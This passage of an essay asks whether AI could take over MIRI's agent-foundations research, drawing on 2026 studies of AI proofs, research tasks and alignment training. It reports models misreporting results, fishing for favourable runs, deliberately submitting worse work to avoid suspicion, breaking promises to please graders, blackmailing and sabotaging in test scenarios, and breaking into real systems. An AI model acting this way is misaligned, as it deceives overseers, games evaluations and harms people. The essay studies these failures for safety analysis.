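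The famous problems also came with exact statements, whereas much of the work in HRAD is figuring out what to state. In logical induction, someone had to think of the market definition before anyone could prove that a program meets it. An AI that can settle the invariant subspace problem might well have managed that proof, but its success on that problem is weak evidence that it would have thought of the definition.

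Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. No machine checks that the Lean theorem states the intended result. Anthropic acknowledges this in its files and lists small differences between the Lean version and the paper, such as an extra factor of two in one estimate. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the auditing site Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof, passed it through three separate checkers, and traced the definitions to confirm that they match the original problem.

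That took outsiders four days because mathematicians agree on what a Hilbert space is. If an AI proved that an agent's successors will be safe, people would have to judge whether the formal definition of "safe" covered everything they cared about, and they have no accepted definition to compare it with.

A correct proof may also teach people little. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found OpenAI's paper impossible to read without AI help. In messages quoted on Aaronson's blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, she called its central device "some crazy recursive construction". A proof that nobody can follow can still be useful, for example if it guarantees that an installer will update an AI correctly. But Soares wanted a theory that would help people understand how a system reasons, and an unreadable one would not do that.

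### Research without a stated problem

In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 less exact tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The best models met 65% of the requirements, and Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) noted in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the work on every task would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it.

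One failure shows why theory might be hard to delegate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra designed a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. The numbers were real, and someone who read only the conclusion could have believed it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that newer models still fell short of the standard on every task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests they may be poor judges of each other's theories.

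Epoch tested invention more directly by checking whether models could rediscover a method they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them for a new way to train language models. It then compared their results with a recently published method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of that method's gains, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5 achieved none.

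Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the good scores. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left its own repeats out of its report.

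One could run a similar experiment for HRAD by giving a model the properties that people wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty in 2014 and seeing whether it came up with something like logical induction. However, recent models were almost certainly trained on text about logical induction. Epoch ran into the same problem, as GPT-6 Astra scored best on Epoch's task apparently because it had memorized part of the published method.

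The contrast with the proofs is partly unfair. Laboratories announce the famous problems that their models solve, sometimes using internal models, and say less about the ones their models fail to solve, whereas Epoch tested public models and reported the failures. Fable 5 and Sol were also no longer the best public models by December. Even so, the contrast fits the difference between the tasks. A model can try many ideas for a proof because a proof checker rejects the bad ones immediately, but there is no equally quick way to reject a bad definition.

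### Does understanding values count against MIRI?

An older objection to delegation was that an AI wouldn't interpret the request as people meant it. Bensinger once considered the idea of telling a young AI to replace its values with good ones once it was smart enough to know what they were. He objected that programmers would have to write that instruction into the machine, which would have no built-in understanding of what they meant by "good". Current language models understand such sentences about as well as people do.

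Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that MIRI should therefore think alignment easier than it once had. He did not claim that MIRI had expected AI to remain ignorant of human values. His point was that MIRI had described two difficulties:

- People had to specify a function that says how good any outcome is, at least as well as an ordinary person could.
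- They had to make an AI care about that function.

He argued that GPT-4 had gone a long way towards solving the first. People could ask it whether an outcome was good and get a sensible answer. These answers mattered because an AI's makers could not use its understanding of values if it lied about them or stayed silent.

Barnett's evidence includes Yudkowsky's story of a genie asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building. The wish mentions only her distance from the building, so the genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a depiction of AI, explaining that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

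MIRI's side replied that the main problem had always been to make an AI care about its intended goal. The agent foundations agenda had already made this point with the example of people, who know what evolution selected for and use birth control anyway. Soares had also written that most of the alignment problem lay in getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all.

Barnett is right that MIRI treated specification as a serious problem in its own right, as the talk makes clear. But an answer from GPT-4 only helps if it remains accurate when a much stronger system searches for outcomes that GPT-4 rates highly. Barnett's standard was the judgement of an average person, who might judge ordinary cases well and still approve a strange plan that would alarm someone better informed.

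The dispute affects HRAD less than the rest of MIRI's agenda, because HRAD was never meant to determine what goals an AI should have. A model can judge many moral dilemmas sensibly without anyone knowing whether its successors will pursue the same goals.

AI's skill with language matters more for timing. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would become so good at language before it could match people in science generally. In 2010 Yudkowsky had endorsed a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Barnett suspected that this expectation explained part of MIRI's pessimism. If it had been correct, an AI able to follow a request for a theory would already have been too dangerous to ask. Instead, people had several years in which models could understand a research question but still needed help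 answering it.

### Knowing what people want and doing something else

Researchers can now measure the distinction between knowing and caring. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which rewarded the model for completing tasks and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what its developers intended or to get a high score from the automated grader.

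Ordinary tests can't tell these two kinds of model apart, because they act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers used documents because a model might disbelieve an instruction in its prompt or recognise it as a test.

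Each copy then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had been given text saying that its developers wanted honesty, and it usually broke the promise anyway, sometimes after its reasoning mentioned the conflict. This supports MIRI's reply to Barnett, but it does not show how often released models behave this way, because developers add safety training before release and the size of the effect varied between tasks.

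Teaching a model to cheat made it more responsive to graders in general. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a copy trained to cheat on tests shifted by an average of 86.

Such a model could still be useful for parts of HRAD. If a proof checker grades its work, the model can earn reward only by finding a valid proof. But if a person grades its new definition of successor trust, the definition only has to be convincing. A reward-seeking AI therefore has the most room to mislead people in the work they find hardest to check.

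Højmark and colleagues described a case from Anthropic's documentation that comes close to this. A Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers to its task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Training on reasons

Developers have also learned to make models behave better in situations they weren't trained on. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work on a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios where the models had a goal and faced an obstacle, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime.

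The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI resisted the temptation to misbehave. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the example responses also discussed the ethics of the situation, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

A very different kind of example produced the same improvement with about 3 million tokens, or pieces of text, as scenarios modelled on the test had with 85 million. These examples were conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The version trained on these conversations also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour.

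The result favours Dewey's 2017 bet on training an AI's reasoning as well as its results. But the reasons in these examples were explanations addressed to users, so the experiment does not show that the model's hidden reasoning followed them.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that training a model on scenarios like those in a test can remove the behavior that would have warned its developers of a wider problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have it.

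The researchers traced the original failure mainly to gaps in the safety training. Nearly all of it consisted of conversations, while the scenarios had the AI using software tools on its own. In these unfamiliar cases, Claude seemed to fall back on what it had learned earlier about AIs in fiction. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Adding descriptions of tools to the safety training helped, even though the model didn't need to use them.

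Højmark and colleagues give a reason to doubt that broader training will be enough. However many situations the training covers, a model that correctly guesses what each grader wants will score as well as one that means well. Developers can then correct the guessing model's mistakes without changing its motive. Kutasov and colleagues' better results on a broader audit don't rule out such a model, because a model may also recognise an audit. The progress is encouraging for someone who wants to hand HRAD over to AI, but it doesn't show how the model would behave when nobody could grade its work.

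### Has the warning arrived?

Dewey expected that if the lack of a theory caused serious problems, some would appear in weaker systems first. Serious failures have appeared while people can still control AI. Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests that had internet access. It found the first three by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, so the fourth incident, from January 2026, came to light only in August.

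So far, researchers have attributed such failures to training. Kutasov and colleagues blamed cases missing from the training, and Højmark and colleagues blamed rewards that a model can earn by pleasing its grader. Neither group traced a failure to a gap in decision theory or an account of logical uncertainty. This is some evidence that HRAD was not what developers lacked at this level of capability, though people who study training will tend to look for causes there.

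Reward-seeking resembles the flaw that Soares and Fallenstein found in AIXI, which has an incentive to seize its own reward channel. Højmark and colleagues warned that a reward-seeker may eventually try to do the same. But Amodei and colleagues also included reward gaming in their 2016 list of practical problems, and they identified it without a theory of ideal reasoning. Reward-seeking is therefore a better reason to take MIRI's warnings seriously than to think that HRAD is needed to anticipate such failures.

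A model that correctly guesses what its graders want also fits Dewey's hope poorly, because its behavior shows no sign of a problem until nobody is grading it or the grader makes a mistake. Højmark and colleagues could detect this tendency only because they had access to the training run and changed what the models believed.

### Would the help come in time?

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a plan to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, as part of an effort to solve the main problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. It disbanded the team working on this less than a year later. According to Owen and Bye, by October 2026 the leading AI companies said they were building automated AI researchers, and many people, including some at those companies, said that AI able to improve itself could be extremely dangerous.

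An AI that can do research in general can work on making AI more capable as well as on making it safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that HRAD would take people ten more years and that dangerous AI is five years away. If AI makes both kinds of work five times as fast, HRAD takes two years and dangerous AI arrives in one, so HRAD is still too late. If AI makes HRAD work twenty times as fast and capabilities work only five times as fast, HRAD takes six months and is ready first.

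The 2026 results give some support to the second case, because AI was much better at proving theorems than at inventing training methods. But faster proofs may not produce the theory in time. If people have to spend one of the ten years on judgements they must make themselves, such as whether a definition is the right one, the theory will arrive no earlier than the danger, even if AI does everything else instantly.

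AI already does some alignment work. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, Claude wrote training conversations about ethical dilemmas, then revised its answers to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without that revision, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of cases instead of about 1%. This work was much easier to delegate than developing a theory of agents, because people had chosen the method and could measure the result.

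The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, made a similar distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) between experimental work, which gives feedback that people can check, and conceptual work, which often has neither experiments nor formal proofs to settle who is right. He thought people had a real chance of automating alignment research safely but could easily fail. He suggested automating the experimental work first and using it to get better at judging AI's output and detecting deception before relying on AI for the conceptual work. HRAD would come late in that order, except for its well-defined mathematical problems.

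The strongest argument against this plan applies even if the AI is honest. People want to hand over HRAD partly because they are confused about it, and the same confusion makes it hard for them to recognise a bad answer. An AI that sincerely believed a wrong theory could persuade them of it, and they might build on it before discovering the mistake. Epoch's researchers caught GPT-6 Astra's false finding because they already knew how to run such an experiment. Nobody has comparable experience building a trustworthy successor to a superhuman AI.

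Carlsmith's order of work partly addresses this problem, because better tools for checking would help with honest mistakes too. People could also ask several systems to attack each proposed theory, though this would be less useful if the systems shared blind spots. Both remedies take time, and a company would have to hold back more capable systems while it tried them. Whether HRAD can be left to AI therefore depends partly on whether companies will wait until they have reason to believe the answer.
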